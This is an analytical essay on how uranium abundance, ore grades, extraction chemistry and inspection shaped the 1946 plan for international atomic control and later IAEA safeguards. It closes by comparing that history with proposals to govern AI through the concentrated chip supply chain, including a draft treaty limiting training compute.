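In 1946 the consultants wrote of "very special geologic conditions", but by 1951 USGS geologists had abandoned the idea that uranium needs unusual conditions to form ore. In *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium*, McKelvey, Page and colleagues (1951) wrote that few elements, if any, are concentrated under "a wider, more varied set of conditions". This is largely because water slowly dissolves most uranium minerals and can carry the metal a long way before sandstone, coal, bone or iron oxide takes it up again.

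### Low prices kept ore out of the count

Because reserves include only ore that companies can mine at a stated price, they can shrink even when the ore in the ground hasn't changed. The price of uranium was about $115 a kilogram in early 1978, but after mid-1979 it fell to about $70 while the cost of production rose. As a result, American reserves shrank drastically, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

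A mine covers its costs if the uranium it recovers from a tonne of rock sells for at least what it cost to mine and treat that tonne. The lowest grade that pays, called the cut-off grade, is therefore

cut-off grade = cost per tonne of rock ÷ (price of uranium × share recovered).

Suppose that mining and treating a tonne of rock costs $10, including $2 for treatment, and that the mill recovers 80 per cent of the uranium. These figures are invented, but the two prices in the table are real. The Manhattan Project paid an average of $3.09 for a kilogram of oxide, and in 1948 buyers were ready to pay South Africa $9 a pound, or $19.84 a kilogram.

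| What the uranium must pay for | Cut-off grade at $3.09 | Cut-off grade at $19.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and treatment ($10 a tonne) | 0.40% | 0.063% |
| Treatment only, because gold pays for the mining ($2 a tonne) | 0.081% | 0.013% |

South African ore with 0.015 per cent uranium oxide would be profitable in only one of the four cases, when the price is high and gold covers the cost of mining. An estimator who assumed the wartime price, or who treated uranium as the mine's only product, would have left this ore out.

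Under the formula that Arneson describes for South Africa, the buyers would pay the producers' certified costs plus a profit and a royalty, up to the agreed ceiling, instead of starting from a market price. How much uranium counted as usable therefore depended largely on how much the two governments were willing to spend.

### Mills could not treat poor ore

A high price is of little use if nobody knows how to extract the uranium. Workers could pick out the richest Congo ore by hand because the uranium mineral was heavy and came in large pieces. When the uranium is scattered through the rock in tiny grains, the mill has to dissolve it, a process called leaching. Workers crush and grind the ore, then mix it with dilute sulphuric acid and usually a chemical that helps the uranium dissolve. If the rock contains a lot of limestone, which would use up the acid, they use sodium carbonate solution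 instead.

Leaching poor ore produces a large volume of liquid that contains iron, aluminium and other metals but very little uranium. Older mills added chemicals to make the uranium settle out as a solid, but much of the iron and aluminium could settle out with it. This problem was worse in weaker solutions. Two methods that spread through the industry in the 1950s solved it by picking out the uranium while it was still dissolved.

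In ion exchange, the liquid flows through a column of small resin beads. Uranium in sulphuric acid forms negatively charged particles, which stick to positively charged points on the beads. Most of the other metals have a positive charge and flow past. When the beads are full, workers wash them with a small amount of salt or acid solution, which releases the uranium in a much more concentrated form. South Africa's first plants used this method.

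In solvent extraction, the mill shakes the liquid with an oily solvent, usually kerosene containing a chemical that binds to uranium. The uranium moves into the oil, which does not mix with water and floats to the top. A second solution then draws the uranium back out of the oil. The mill can reuse both the solvent and the resin, so neither method consumes much expensive material per kilogram of uranium.

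Both methods made it cheaper to separate uranium from the liquid, but neither reduced the amount of rock to be dug up, ground and soaked. The first industrial successes with very poor ore therefore came where a company had already ground the rock to extract gold. According to Arneson, researchers had largely worked out by 1949 how to turn gold-mill waste into a concentrate containing 1 to 3 per cent oxide. If the waste contained 0.015 per cent, the concentrate was 67 to 200 times richer.

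The Manhattan Project passed over the waste, or tailings, from the vanadium mills at Rifle, Colorado, and Monticello, Utah, because it contained too little uranium. With a cheaper process, the same tailings might have counted as a reserve.

### Secrecy

Because of secrecy, hardly any prospectors knew before August 1945 that governments wanted uranium, so even a generous price could not have led them to search for it. Chenoweth contrasts this with the period after 1947, when the US Atomic Energy Commission published its prices and bonuses and set off a search "unsurpassed in any other metal".

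The other effect was on what geologists could learn from one another. Those inside the secret programme shared a good deal. Union Mines and the USGS both searched the published literature, and together they developed an instrument for measuring radioactivity in drill holes. McKelvey and colleagues credit the Union Mines literature search with the recovery of uranium from South African gold ore, but they wrote this in a confidential report of which the USGS made only 44 copies. In 1949 Arneson still considered it imperative to keep the tonnages and grades of South African ore secret.

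Some people who could have used the secret surveys to find uranium were not allowed to. Union Carbide had carried out the wartime survey through Union Mines, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the company's mining subsidiary from using the results to acquire public land for uranium exploration.

Secrecy probably held back discovery less than low prices did. The Commission's geologists had the Union Mines reports and used them to plan drilling across the Colorado Plateau, while private prospectors made major finds without them. Charles Steen's ore near Moab was in a formation that the wartime surveyors had hardly examined, so their maps would have helped him little. Secrecy may have done more harm to the debate over the plan, because outside geologists could not point out how much the secret totals depended on the minimum ore grade counted.

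### How much more uranium is there in poorer rock?

In 1950 the American geologist Samuel Lasky published a rule about copper that later writers applied to other metals. He studied large deposits in which rich rock fades gradually into poor rock. As a company accepts poorer rock, the tonnage it can count grows by a constant factor for each equal step down in average grade. In symbols,

*g* = *a* − *b* log *T*,

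where *T* is the total tonnage of ore counted so far, *g* is its average grade, and *a* and *b* are numbers that differ from one deposit to another.

An imaginary deposit has 10 million tonnes of ore at an average of 0.20 per cent metal, and the tonnage doubles each time the average falls by 0.02 percentage points. At 0.18 per cent there are 20 million tonnes of ore, and the metal they contain has risen from 20,000 to 36,000 tonnes. At 0.04 per cent there are 2,560 million tonnes of ore, containing about a million tonnes of metal.

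One more step takes the average to 0.02 per cent and the tonnage to 5,120 million. The rock has doubled and the average has halved, so the total amount of metal stays the same and the added rock would have to contain none. If the average fell further, the total would shrink as the company added rock, which is impossible. DeYoung (1981), in *The Lasky cumulative tonnage-grade relationship*, found the rule consistent with other studies of ore deposits, but warned that it fails in this way below some limiting grade and that people had sometimes misinterpreted it.

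The rule can also fail well above that limit. In *Grade Tonnage Relationships*, researchers at the School of Mines of Paris asked whether the copper grade at the edge of a known orebody falls gradually or suddenly. If it falls suddenly, there may be little poor ore around the rich ore. A poor deposit also doesn't have to be large. *Grade and Tonnage Relationships Among Copper Deposits* (1975), a study of 267 deposits, concluded that a deposit's size and grade probably have different geological causes.

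Deffeyes and MacGregor (1980), in *World Uranium Resources*, estimated that the world's recoverable uranium grows about 300-fold for each tenfold fall in ore grade. They assumed that uranium grades in the earth's crust follow a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the grades form a bell shape. On this curve, most rock has a grade close to a few grams per tonne, and the ores that companies mine are in the thin tail of unusually rich rock. Each step from rich ore towards poor ore therefore takes in much more rock than the last. Deffeyes and MacGregor found that one curve could fit both the uranium content of different kinds of rock and the record of what companies had mined.

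If the 300-fold estimate is right, halving the grade gives between five and six times as much uranium. But the cost does not fall, because a tenfold fall in grade also means handling ten times as much rock for each tonne of uranium. Producing 300 times as much uranium would therefore require 3,000 times as much rock.

Deffeyes and MacGregor admitted that they had no rigorous statistical reason to expect a log-normal curve, and that uranium forms a wide variety of deposits. The estimate also applies only to the steep part of the curve, since a bell curve flattens near its peak. A smooth curve for the whole crust cannot show whether a particular country has ore at a particular grade.

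The American estimates of the time give the idea some support. Butler and colleagues gave figures of 525,000 tons of uranium at 0.015 per cent for Florida phosphate and 1,400 tons at 0.14 per cent for Colorado Plateau ore. The phosphate's grade was about nine times lower, but it held 375 times as much uranium, which is close to the relation between grade and quantity that Deffeyes and MacGregor later estimated. The match may be luck, because with the Union Mines estimate for the plateau in place of the USGS one, the phosphate held only about 75 times as much. Both comparisons depend on how well the plateau had been explored, and it later proved to hold far more uranium than either estimate.

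By 1951 the gap had widened. McKelvey and colleagues counted 2,800 tons of uranium in known American reserves with a grade above 0.1 per cent, excluding several recent discoveries. They counted about 1.5 million tons in rock with a grade between 0.008 and 0.1 per cent. Black shale alone held about 1.2 million of those tons and accounted for most of the increase.

Lieberman was more pessimistic. He concluded from the record of American discoveries that little high-grade ore remained to be found. He could be right even if Deffeyes and MacGregor were right about the total amount of uranium, since most of the uranium on their curve is in lower-grade rock.

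### One hundred tons of uranium

Groves thought an atomic project needed a stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. If the stock were all uranium, that would be about 118 tons of oxide. The table shows how much ore would contain this amount, before losses in the mill.

| Ore | Oxide in the ore | Ore needed (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo, 1942 | 68% | 173 |
| Colorado Plateau, average of wartime reserves | 0.20% | 59,000 |
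| Swedish black shale | 0.03% | 393,000 |
| Florida phosphate | 0.018% | 667,000 |
| South African gold ore | 0.015% | 786,000 |

The Congo grade comes from the mine's output in 1942, when 1,021 tons of ore held about 696 tons of oxide. It is a little lower than the grade Summerscales gives for typical ore. The Swedish grade comes from Byers (1978), in *Principal uranium deposits of the world*, who called it uncommonly high for black shale.

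The Congo ore would fill five 40-ton railway wagons, and the South African ore would fill nearly 20,000. If the South African mill recovered only three-quarters of the uranium, it would need more than a million tons of ore. The mill would also need acid, water, power and somewhere to put the waste.

Poor ore therefore changes the problem of control in two ways. A government could get uranium in more places, because a country without rich veins may still have phosphate, shale or gold mines. Each mining operation would also be much larger, unless the country was already mining the rock for another purpose, as South Africa was for gold.

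### What could the planners have known?

The planners were right that uranium was scarce in the short run. In early 1946 the Soviet Union was short of ore, and Western governments feared they would be too. Low-grade ore was plentiful, but it could not relieve either shortage without mines and mills, which took until 1952 to build in South Africa.

They were also partly right about geology. Very rich ore is unusual. McKelvey and colleagues found that ore with more than 0.5 per cent uranium came principally from veins. According to Byers, veins and other small, relatively rich deposits supplied only about 20 per cent of the world's production. The larger deposits are also unevenly distributed, and a later USGS report describes most of the world's important deposits as clustered in a few areas or provinces. But such a province can cover a large region, and several were still unknown in 1946.

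The planners' most avoidable mistake was to treat rich ore and usable ore as nearly the same. The Manhattan Project had already made uranium cheaply from vanadium waste, and a British report of August 1945 had described South Africa's large reserves. Working outside the secret programme, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) argued in *The Absolute Weapon* that ore was a small part of the cost of a bomb, so a government could afford to use much poorer deposits. Yale circulated the study as a restricted draft in February 1946. It compared uranium with gold, which companies commonly mined from rock containing a fifth of an ounce per ton. Vast quantities of granite held at least that much uranium per ton.

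The comparison with gold made granite look too promising, because an ounce of gold could pay for far more digging than an ounce of uranium. But the argument about cost was sound, and the consultants could have tested it by asking for a list of the world's deposits at several grades and prices. Groves had already given Patterson a rough version of such a list in December 1945.

Officials had more excuse for misjudging how soon mills could treat poor ore, since a promising laboratory process can take decades to become an industry. But the "revolution in extraction technique" that the Combined Policy Committee heard about needed less new science than the phrase suggests. During the war, the Manhattan Project had purified uranium by solvent extraction with ether and had used ion exchange to separate fission products. Chemists still had to make these methods cheap enough for huge quantities of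 dirty liquid. By mid-1947, about eighteen months after the committee met, they had an effective process for the South African ore.

Nobody in 1946 could reasonably have predicted how much rich ore prospectors would find in the next decade, or where. Even with five more years of evidence, McKelvey and colleagues thought discoveries of American ore above 0.1 per cent were unlikely to add more than 2,000 tons of uranium a year. In 1960 American mines produced nearly seven times that amount.

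## Would plentiful uranium have defeated the plan?

Plentiful uranium would probably have defeated the plan as the consultants wrote it, but not every form of international control. If many more countries had usable ore, the Authority would have had to rely much more on watching enrichment plants, reactors and the chemical works that extract plutonium. But the negotiations failed because of politics, stalling in 1946 before anyone knew how plentiful uranium was.

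If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan in 1947, prospectors would have found the uranium we now know about more slowly than they did, because the American government paid for the uranium rush of the 1950s mainly to get bombs. Under the plan, only the Authority could have prospected and mined, and it would have needed little uranium until countries built nuclear power stations. By the mid-1960s, the latest date the consultants seem to have had in mind, the world would have had far fewer working mines than it did. But the Authority's geologists would still have been looking for ore, and so would any government that meant to cheat. The Authority would have had to guard many deposits, most of which it had little reason to mine.

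### More land and more owners

The survey would have run into trouble first. The consultants expected to need less access as geologists ruled out regions, but each unexpected find would have given the Authority a reason to stay. The majority on the UN Atomic Energy Commission later worked out rules for these searches, and the commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) has separate entries for areas known to contain uranium or thorium and areas not known to contain them. The control agency would make routine aerial surveys of the known areas, and military reservations would not be exempt from inspection. More discoveries would therefore have put more territory under regular observation, including parts of Soviet Central Asia and the Urals.

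A longer survey would also have delayed the rest of the plan if the Authority had to certify its control of raw materials first. Meanwhile, the American plants and stockpiles would have stayed in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Every extra year of surveying would have prolonged that advantage, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs abolished before control began.

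The Authority would also have had more owners to compensate, and the sums could have been large. At the highest prices buyers were ready to pay in 1948, the South African contract alone would have cost more than $220 million, over eight times what the Manhattan Project paid for all its uranium.

But the Authority might have paid much less than that. The South African price covered the cost of producing the oxide, which owners would not have borne if the Authority had left their uranium in the ground. The price was also high because governments wanted bombs. If a treaty had made the Authority the only lawful buyer, most uranium would have been worth little to its owners. Compensating them would have required many more negotiations, but it probably would not have bankrupted the Authority.

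### Uranium in other people's rock

By-product uranium was a more serious problem because the Authority could not close the mines. Farmers needed phosphate fertiliser, and in 1946 many countries depended on coal. By 1951 McKelvey and colleagues were mapping areas of the United States where phosphate, shale, coal or lignite contained uranium. Most of this rock contained too little uranium to matter, but a phosphate works could have hidden uranium production as effectively as a gold mine could.

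The UN Atomic Energy Commission predicted in its first report that a good deal of uranium would come from very low-grade ores that also contained other valuable elements. It also warned about waste heaps and open workings. Guards can check everything that comes up the shaft of an underground mine, but at a shallow, spread-out deposit they might have to fence and patrol the whole area.

Large lawful flows of uranium are also hard to measure exactly. The Commission thought that good management at some refineries could keep the error in a year's accounts to about 1 per cent of the material entering the plant. American mines produced about 16,000 tonnes of oxide in 1960, containing about 13,600 tonnes of uranium. One per cent of that is 136 tonnes, more than the 100 tons that Groves thought an atomic project needed. Accidental errors at different refineries would partly cancel out, but a dishonest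 manager could hide a steady diversion among them. To address this, the consultants proposed that the Authority run the refineries itself. Under inspection alone, the amount that could be diverted unnoticed would have grown with the industry.

### Why control could still have worked

Even if uranium had been plentiful, the treaty would still have made any unauthorised mine a violation in itself. This rule would have helped only where mining for other purposes could not provide cover.

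Mining poor ore also takes so much digging that aircraft could photograph a new operation. In South Africa, 100 tons of uranium required digging nearly 800,000 tons of rock. Soviet mines escaped Western notice in the 1940s, but Western governments had no right to fly over or visit them, and the plan would have provided both rights. The Commission concluded that safeguards should be strictest at rich mines and could be looser at poor ones, because a thief would have to remove far more poor ore to obtain a useful amount of uranium. The number of places to monitor would therefore have grown faster than the work of monitoring them.

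The Commission had also stopped relying on ownership of the mines. The table lists its December 1946 findings on each stage of production.

| Stage | Adequate safeguard at declared sites | Difficulty of finding secret sites |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and mills | Inspectors and guards, with full access and their own weighing and testing | Mines have distinctive features that help |
| Refineries | The same, plus the right to shut the plant for a stock count | Harder than at the other stages of processing |
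| Enrichment plants | Management by the international agency | Distinctive features help |
| Reactors | Licensing, inspection, supervision or international management, depending on size and design | Distinctive features help |
| Plants that extract plutonium | International management, except at small research reactors | Distinctive features help |

The Commission concluded that secret manufacture of the bomb itself would be almost impossible to detect, so the agency had to stop anyone from accumulating the material for one. The Commission insisted that the agency manage the enrichment and plutonium plants, partly because nobody could yet measure what went in and out of them accurately enough. Even with better measurements, it would have wanted international managers because these plants were so dangerous.

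Under this scheme the Authority could have left gold and phosphate companies in business and sent inspectors to their mills. The Commission expected to need few inspectors compared with mine workers, and pointed out that governments already inspected mines of precious minerals, where even small thefts matter. More mines would have meant more inspectors, but the Authority would not have had to buy or run an industry in every country with ore.

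A government with secret uranium would also have had to hide a reactor and a plutonium plant. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors had an 80 per cent chance of finding a secret mine and a 70 per cent chance of finding each of the other two sites. If these chances were independent, all three sites would stay hidden less than 2 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018). If plentiful uranium cut the chance of finding the mine to 20 per cent, all three would stay hidden about 7 per cent of the time. Inspectors would still catch most cheats, but often later, leaving other countries less time to respond. The risk would be greater if the government could close off a whole region, because the same secrecy would protect all three sites.

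Plentiful uranium would therefore have done the most harm to the survey, the ownership of deposits and the early warning from mines, and much less to the control of enrichment and plutonium. The consultants would have had to give up hope of light inspection at the later stages, one of the plan's main attractions. A system closer to the Commission's could still have worked if governments had accepted many more inspectors.

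### Why the negotiations failed

The plan failed before governments could find out whether plentiful uranium would have defeated it. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They do not think clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan.

One cause of the plan's failure was that inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. Another was the order of the plan's steps, which Wallace criticised at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe call the early survey of raw materials a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned where Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process with little to lose. More deposits would have made both problems worse, but both existed anyway. The Soviet government did not want foreign surveyors on its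 territory even if they would find very little.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to make the concessions it required. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Stalin was fully committed to his own bomb after August 1945, and that historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan in 1946, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building the bomb. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran had meanwhile increased distrust between the two countries.

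Zaidi and Dafoe list changes that might have produced a different result, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or equal military power on both sides. None of these changes concerns uranium. They admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, which makes their account of Stalin's intentions less secure. But the order of events supports them, since the talks stalled before the new extraction processes and the big discoveries.

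### The expected monopoly

Belief in scarcity may have made agreement harder. The consultants used it to argue that control was workable. Other Americans used a related belief, that the Soviet Union had little good ore, to argue that the United States could keep its monopoly for many years. Anyone who expected a twenty-year monopoly had much more to lose by signing a treaty than someone who expected a four-year one.

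Officials in Washington who expected other countries to build a bomb soon were generally more open to international control. Bush and Conant, who thought other countries could catch up within four years, advised in 1944 that the United States could not monopolise raw materials. They proposed international inspection and the free exchange of scientific information. Groves, who expected the Soviet Union to take about twenty years, opposed giving up the bomb unless the world could enforceably outlaw war itself. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many policymakers were not worried enough about an arms race to make concessions, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium. Some also thought the monopoly gave the United States diplomatic leverage over other countries.

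It is hard to tell how much of this was due to uranium. Americans also underestimated Soviet industry. According to a wartime joke in Washington, the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Groves may also have been more willing to believe in a long monopoly because he wanted to keep the bomb. When the monopoly ended in 1949, the United States developed the hydrogen bomb rather than return to the plan. If officials had known in 1946 that the Soviet Union would soon have enough uranium, some might have taken the negotiations more seriously, but others would have wanted more bombs.

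### Where safeguards begin

The international controls that governments eventually accepted leave mines in national hands. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They may still mine uranium, run reactors and even enrich uranium, as long as they declare the material and use it peacefully. The consultants had rejected such a system in 1946.

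The main rules are in a model agreement known as INFCIRC/153. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, explained in 2015 how its paragraph 34 treats uranium at different stages:

- Under 34(a), a country must report exports of uranium or thorium that has not reached the stage described in 34(c), if the buyer wants it for nuclear purposes.
- Under 34(b), it must report imports of such material for nuclear purposes.
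- Under 34(c), full accounting and inspection begin when material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it.

The agreement explicitly excludes material in mining or ore processing from safeguards. A country that mined uranium for its own use therefore had nothing to report until it had purified it. Phosphate containing uranium could cross a border without a report if the buyer wanted it for fertiliser. In the 1980s Iraq extracted uranium from phosphate at Al-Qaim, and inspectors learned the extent of its secret enrichment programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

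In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, which countries may choose to accept. It requires annual reports on uranium and thorium holdings, and on imports and exports for non-nuclear purposes, and it gives inspectors wider access. The protocol published by the UK government (2018) covers the location, operating status and annual production of uranium mines, but only those that produce for a country without nuclear weapons. These requirements are less detailed than the accounting that applies to purified uranium. The reports show the IAEA which mines a government admits to having, and can help it notice others.

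The IAEA has since moved the start of full safeguards closer to the mine. For many years it applied them to the output of conversion plants, which turn uranium into the gas used for enrichment. In 2003 it decided to start with an earlier product, purified uranyl nitrate. In Canada this brought the Blind River refinery under safeguards for the first time, but not the tens of thousands of drums of uranium concentrate stored there.

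By 2015 the IAEA was considering whether to apply safeguards to some uranium concentrate, because a few suppliers were advertising concentrate pure enough to make fuel without further conversion. *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate*, a paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, asks whether this purity means safeguards should extend to mines and mills. Mining companies have also expanded into countries with few nuclear regulations, and the IAEA has called control of concentrate a potential weak link in the supply chain.

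### Why control moved to enrichment and plutonium

Monitoring uranium mines is a poor way to detect the loss of enough material for a single bomb. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as roughly the amount a country might need to make one. That is about 1/6,000 of world mine production in 2024, far too little to show up reliably in the industry's accounts. Nuclear power stations also need a steady supply of uranium, which many countries can provide, so governments that wanted nuclear electricity could not treat every national mine as a sign that a country was preparing for war.

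The products of enrichment and reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, need much less further work before they can go into a weapon, and the IAEA's corresponding amount for plutonium is only 8 kilograms. For decades few countries could build either kind of plant, so governments that had the technology could refuse to sell it. They refused more systematically after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In these respects control followed the Commission's priorities of 1946, although the plants mostly stayed under national management.

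Enrichment did not remain a chokepoint either, meaning a stage with so few suppliers that they can control what follows. The consultants knew only the enormous enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* guessed that such plants would always be huge and need a lot of power, but added that this was "not a law of nature". The consultants hoped that tracking electricity use would help the Authority find secret plants.

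Gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, use a small fraction of the electricity and fit into much smaller buildings. Inspectors therefore have much less to look for than they would have had with Oak Ridge. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Centrifuge plants still need uranium, which gives the IAEA another reason to track the metal from the mine onward.

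## Which plans for controlling AI depend on few places making the chips?

Plans that would track or withhold new AI chips depend on few places making them. Rules about how data centres use the chips they already have depend much less on that. American export controls are mainly of the first kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that combines both kinds of measure.

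Training a leading AI system takes an enormous amount of computing power, most of which comes from specialised chips that only a few factories can make. A body that watched those factories could know who received the chips, much as the consultants in 1946 intended the Atomic Development Authority to know who had uranium by controlling the mines.

### From design to data centre

A chip begins as a design for billions of tiny switches and the wiring between them. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of AI chips, which carry out very large numbers of multiplications at once. Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own data centres. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms.

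The foundry prints the design onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For the finest patterns it uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is about one-thirtieth that of violet light. The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines. In each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off the light, and mirrors direct it onto the wafer. A foundry can print fairly fine patterns with older machines by exposing the wafer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

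The foundry builds up the chip in layers over several months by repeatedly coating, exposing and etching the wafer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced processors. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

AI processors need a fast supply of data to avoid sitting idle, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips with vertical connections that let a lot of data move at once. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM production. The next step, packaging, joins the processor and several of these stacks on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC does much of this work too.

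Other companies mount the finished chips in servers, and data centre operators connect thousands of them with fast cables and supply power and cooling. Data centres are the least concentrated step. A few American companies own many of the largest, but smaller data centres operate all over the world.

### How concentrated is each step?

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports the research firm TrendForce's estimate of TSMC's share of contract chipmaking. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) adds the shares of TSMC's rivals. For memory, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports figures from Counterpoint Research in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Chip design is harder to measure, but The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimate of how much of the world's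 high-bandwidth memory goes to Nvidia. The 2025 figures come from Scher and colleagues.

| Step | Leading suppliers | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia 58% | Demand for high-bandwidth memory, 2026 |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | Production, 2025 |
| All contract chipmaking | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | Sales, second quarter of 2026 |
| Most advanced processors for AI | TSMC about 90% | Market share, 2025 |
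| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Sales, second quarter of 2026 (rounded) |

The two TSMC figures differ because the lower one includes simple chips for products such as cars and household appliances. TSMC's share of that wider market grew from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025 (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*).

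The drafters of a treaty would need to know how many suppliers there are, and that number can stay the same when the leader's share changes. SK hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory fell from 64 to 50 per cent in a year, but Samsung gained most of the difference, so inspectors would still have had the same three companies to visit. Nvidia has lost market share to chips designed by Google and Amazon, but TSMC makes those too. A new manufacturer would matter more than these shifts in share. China's CXMT already had 9 per cent of the market for DRAM, the type of chip stacked to make high-bandwidth memory, in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

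Inspectors would also need to know how many factories each company runs. Scher and colleagues write that TSMC makes most AI chips with versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. By this count, chips in 2025 came from fewer places than uranium did during the Manhattan Project, at least at the stage of making the processor.

### The argument for controlling compute

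Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave four reasons for thinking compute easier to govern than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. Large data centres are detectable because they need so many chips and so much power. Chips are physical goods, so a supplier can refuse to sell them. Governments can count chips and measure their performance. A few companies control the supply chain.

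The last of these properties is closest to the concentration assumption. If dozens of countries made advanced chips, a large data centre would still use as much electricity, and an inspector could still count the chips inside, but one supplier's refusal to sell would achieve little. Sastry and colleagues also saw limits to their approach, because better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system, and a government that controls compute gains a power it could abuse.

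### What the draft treaty would limit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every mental task. They believe that building it with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction. Many researchers consider extinction less likely, but the chip provisions would face the same practical problems however large the danger is.

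The treaty would limit the number of calculations used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
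| Further training of an existing system, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. By mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 systems with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. One of them, the Chinese system DeepSeek-V3, used about three times that much. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

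A limit on calculations is useful only if inspectors know about the chips that could perform them. The treaty would therefore require countries to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The time they need for a training run is

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

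Scher and colleagues assume that each chip runs at half its top speed for low-precision numbers, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, the owner of a legal unmonitored group of sixteen chips could break the lower limit of 10²² FLOP fairly easily, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to break the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

By the same formula, about 390 chips would reach the prohibited level in a month, and they would cost around $12 million at the 2025 price. If factories made a million such chips, a thief would need only 0.04 per cent of them. Uranium refineries posed a similar problem, but chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them instead of estimating the contents of a pile of ore.

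### Finding the chips that already exist

Perfect monitoring of factories would still miss the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues insist on finding these because even a small fraction could be enough to train a dangerous system. Each country would have 120 days to gather its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

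To find undeclared chips, governments would check sales records and electricity use, interview data centre technicians and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 is therefore well below the number they are confident of finding, and the 390 chips in the calculation above fall in the uncertain range.

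Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use or repeat some of the declared calculations to check the owner's account. They could also require slow connections between chips. This would hinder training but still allow owners to run finished systems, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

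Scher and colleagues would let companies keep ownership of their chips, whereas the consultants in 1946 proposed international ownership. Owners of small groups of chips might have to move them to a larger facility and use them over the internet. On ownership, the treaty is closer to what the UN Atomic Energy Commission proposed for mines.

The registers would also revive the Soviet objection that inspection would show an enemy where to attack. Scher and colleagues say that chips in a few known places are easier to "surveil and strike in a crisis". They regard this as an advantage because it would discourage governments from breaking the treaty, but a government that expected to be the target might disagree.

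### Watching the factories

Scher and colleagues call the AI chip supply chain "narrow and specialized" and conclude that it would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to duplicate in secret. Inspectors would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the chips through testing, packaging and assembly until they were installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

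The treaty is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. A member could normally buy AI chips from another member, but would need the agreement of every country on the governing council to buy equipment. A chip is typically used for only a few years, but a country that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could keep making chips for many years. Sales of chips or equipment to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused. The council could limit how many AI chips the world made each year, so that no member could build up a large stock before leaving.

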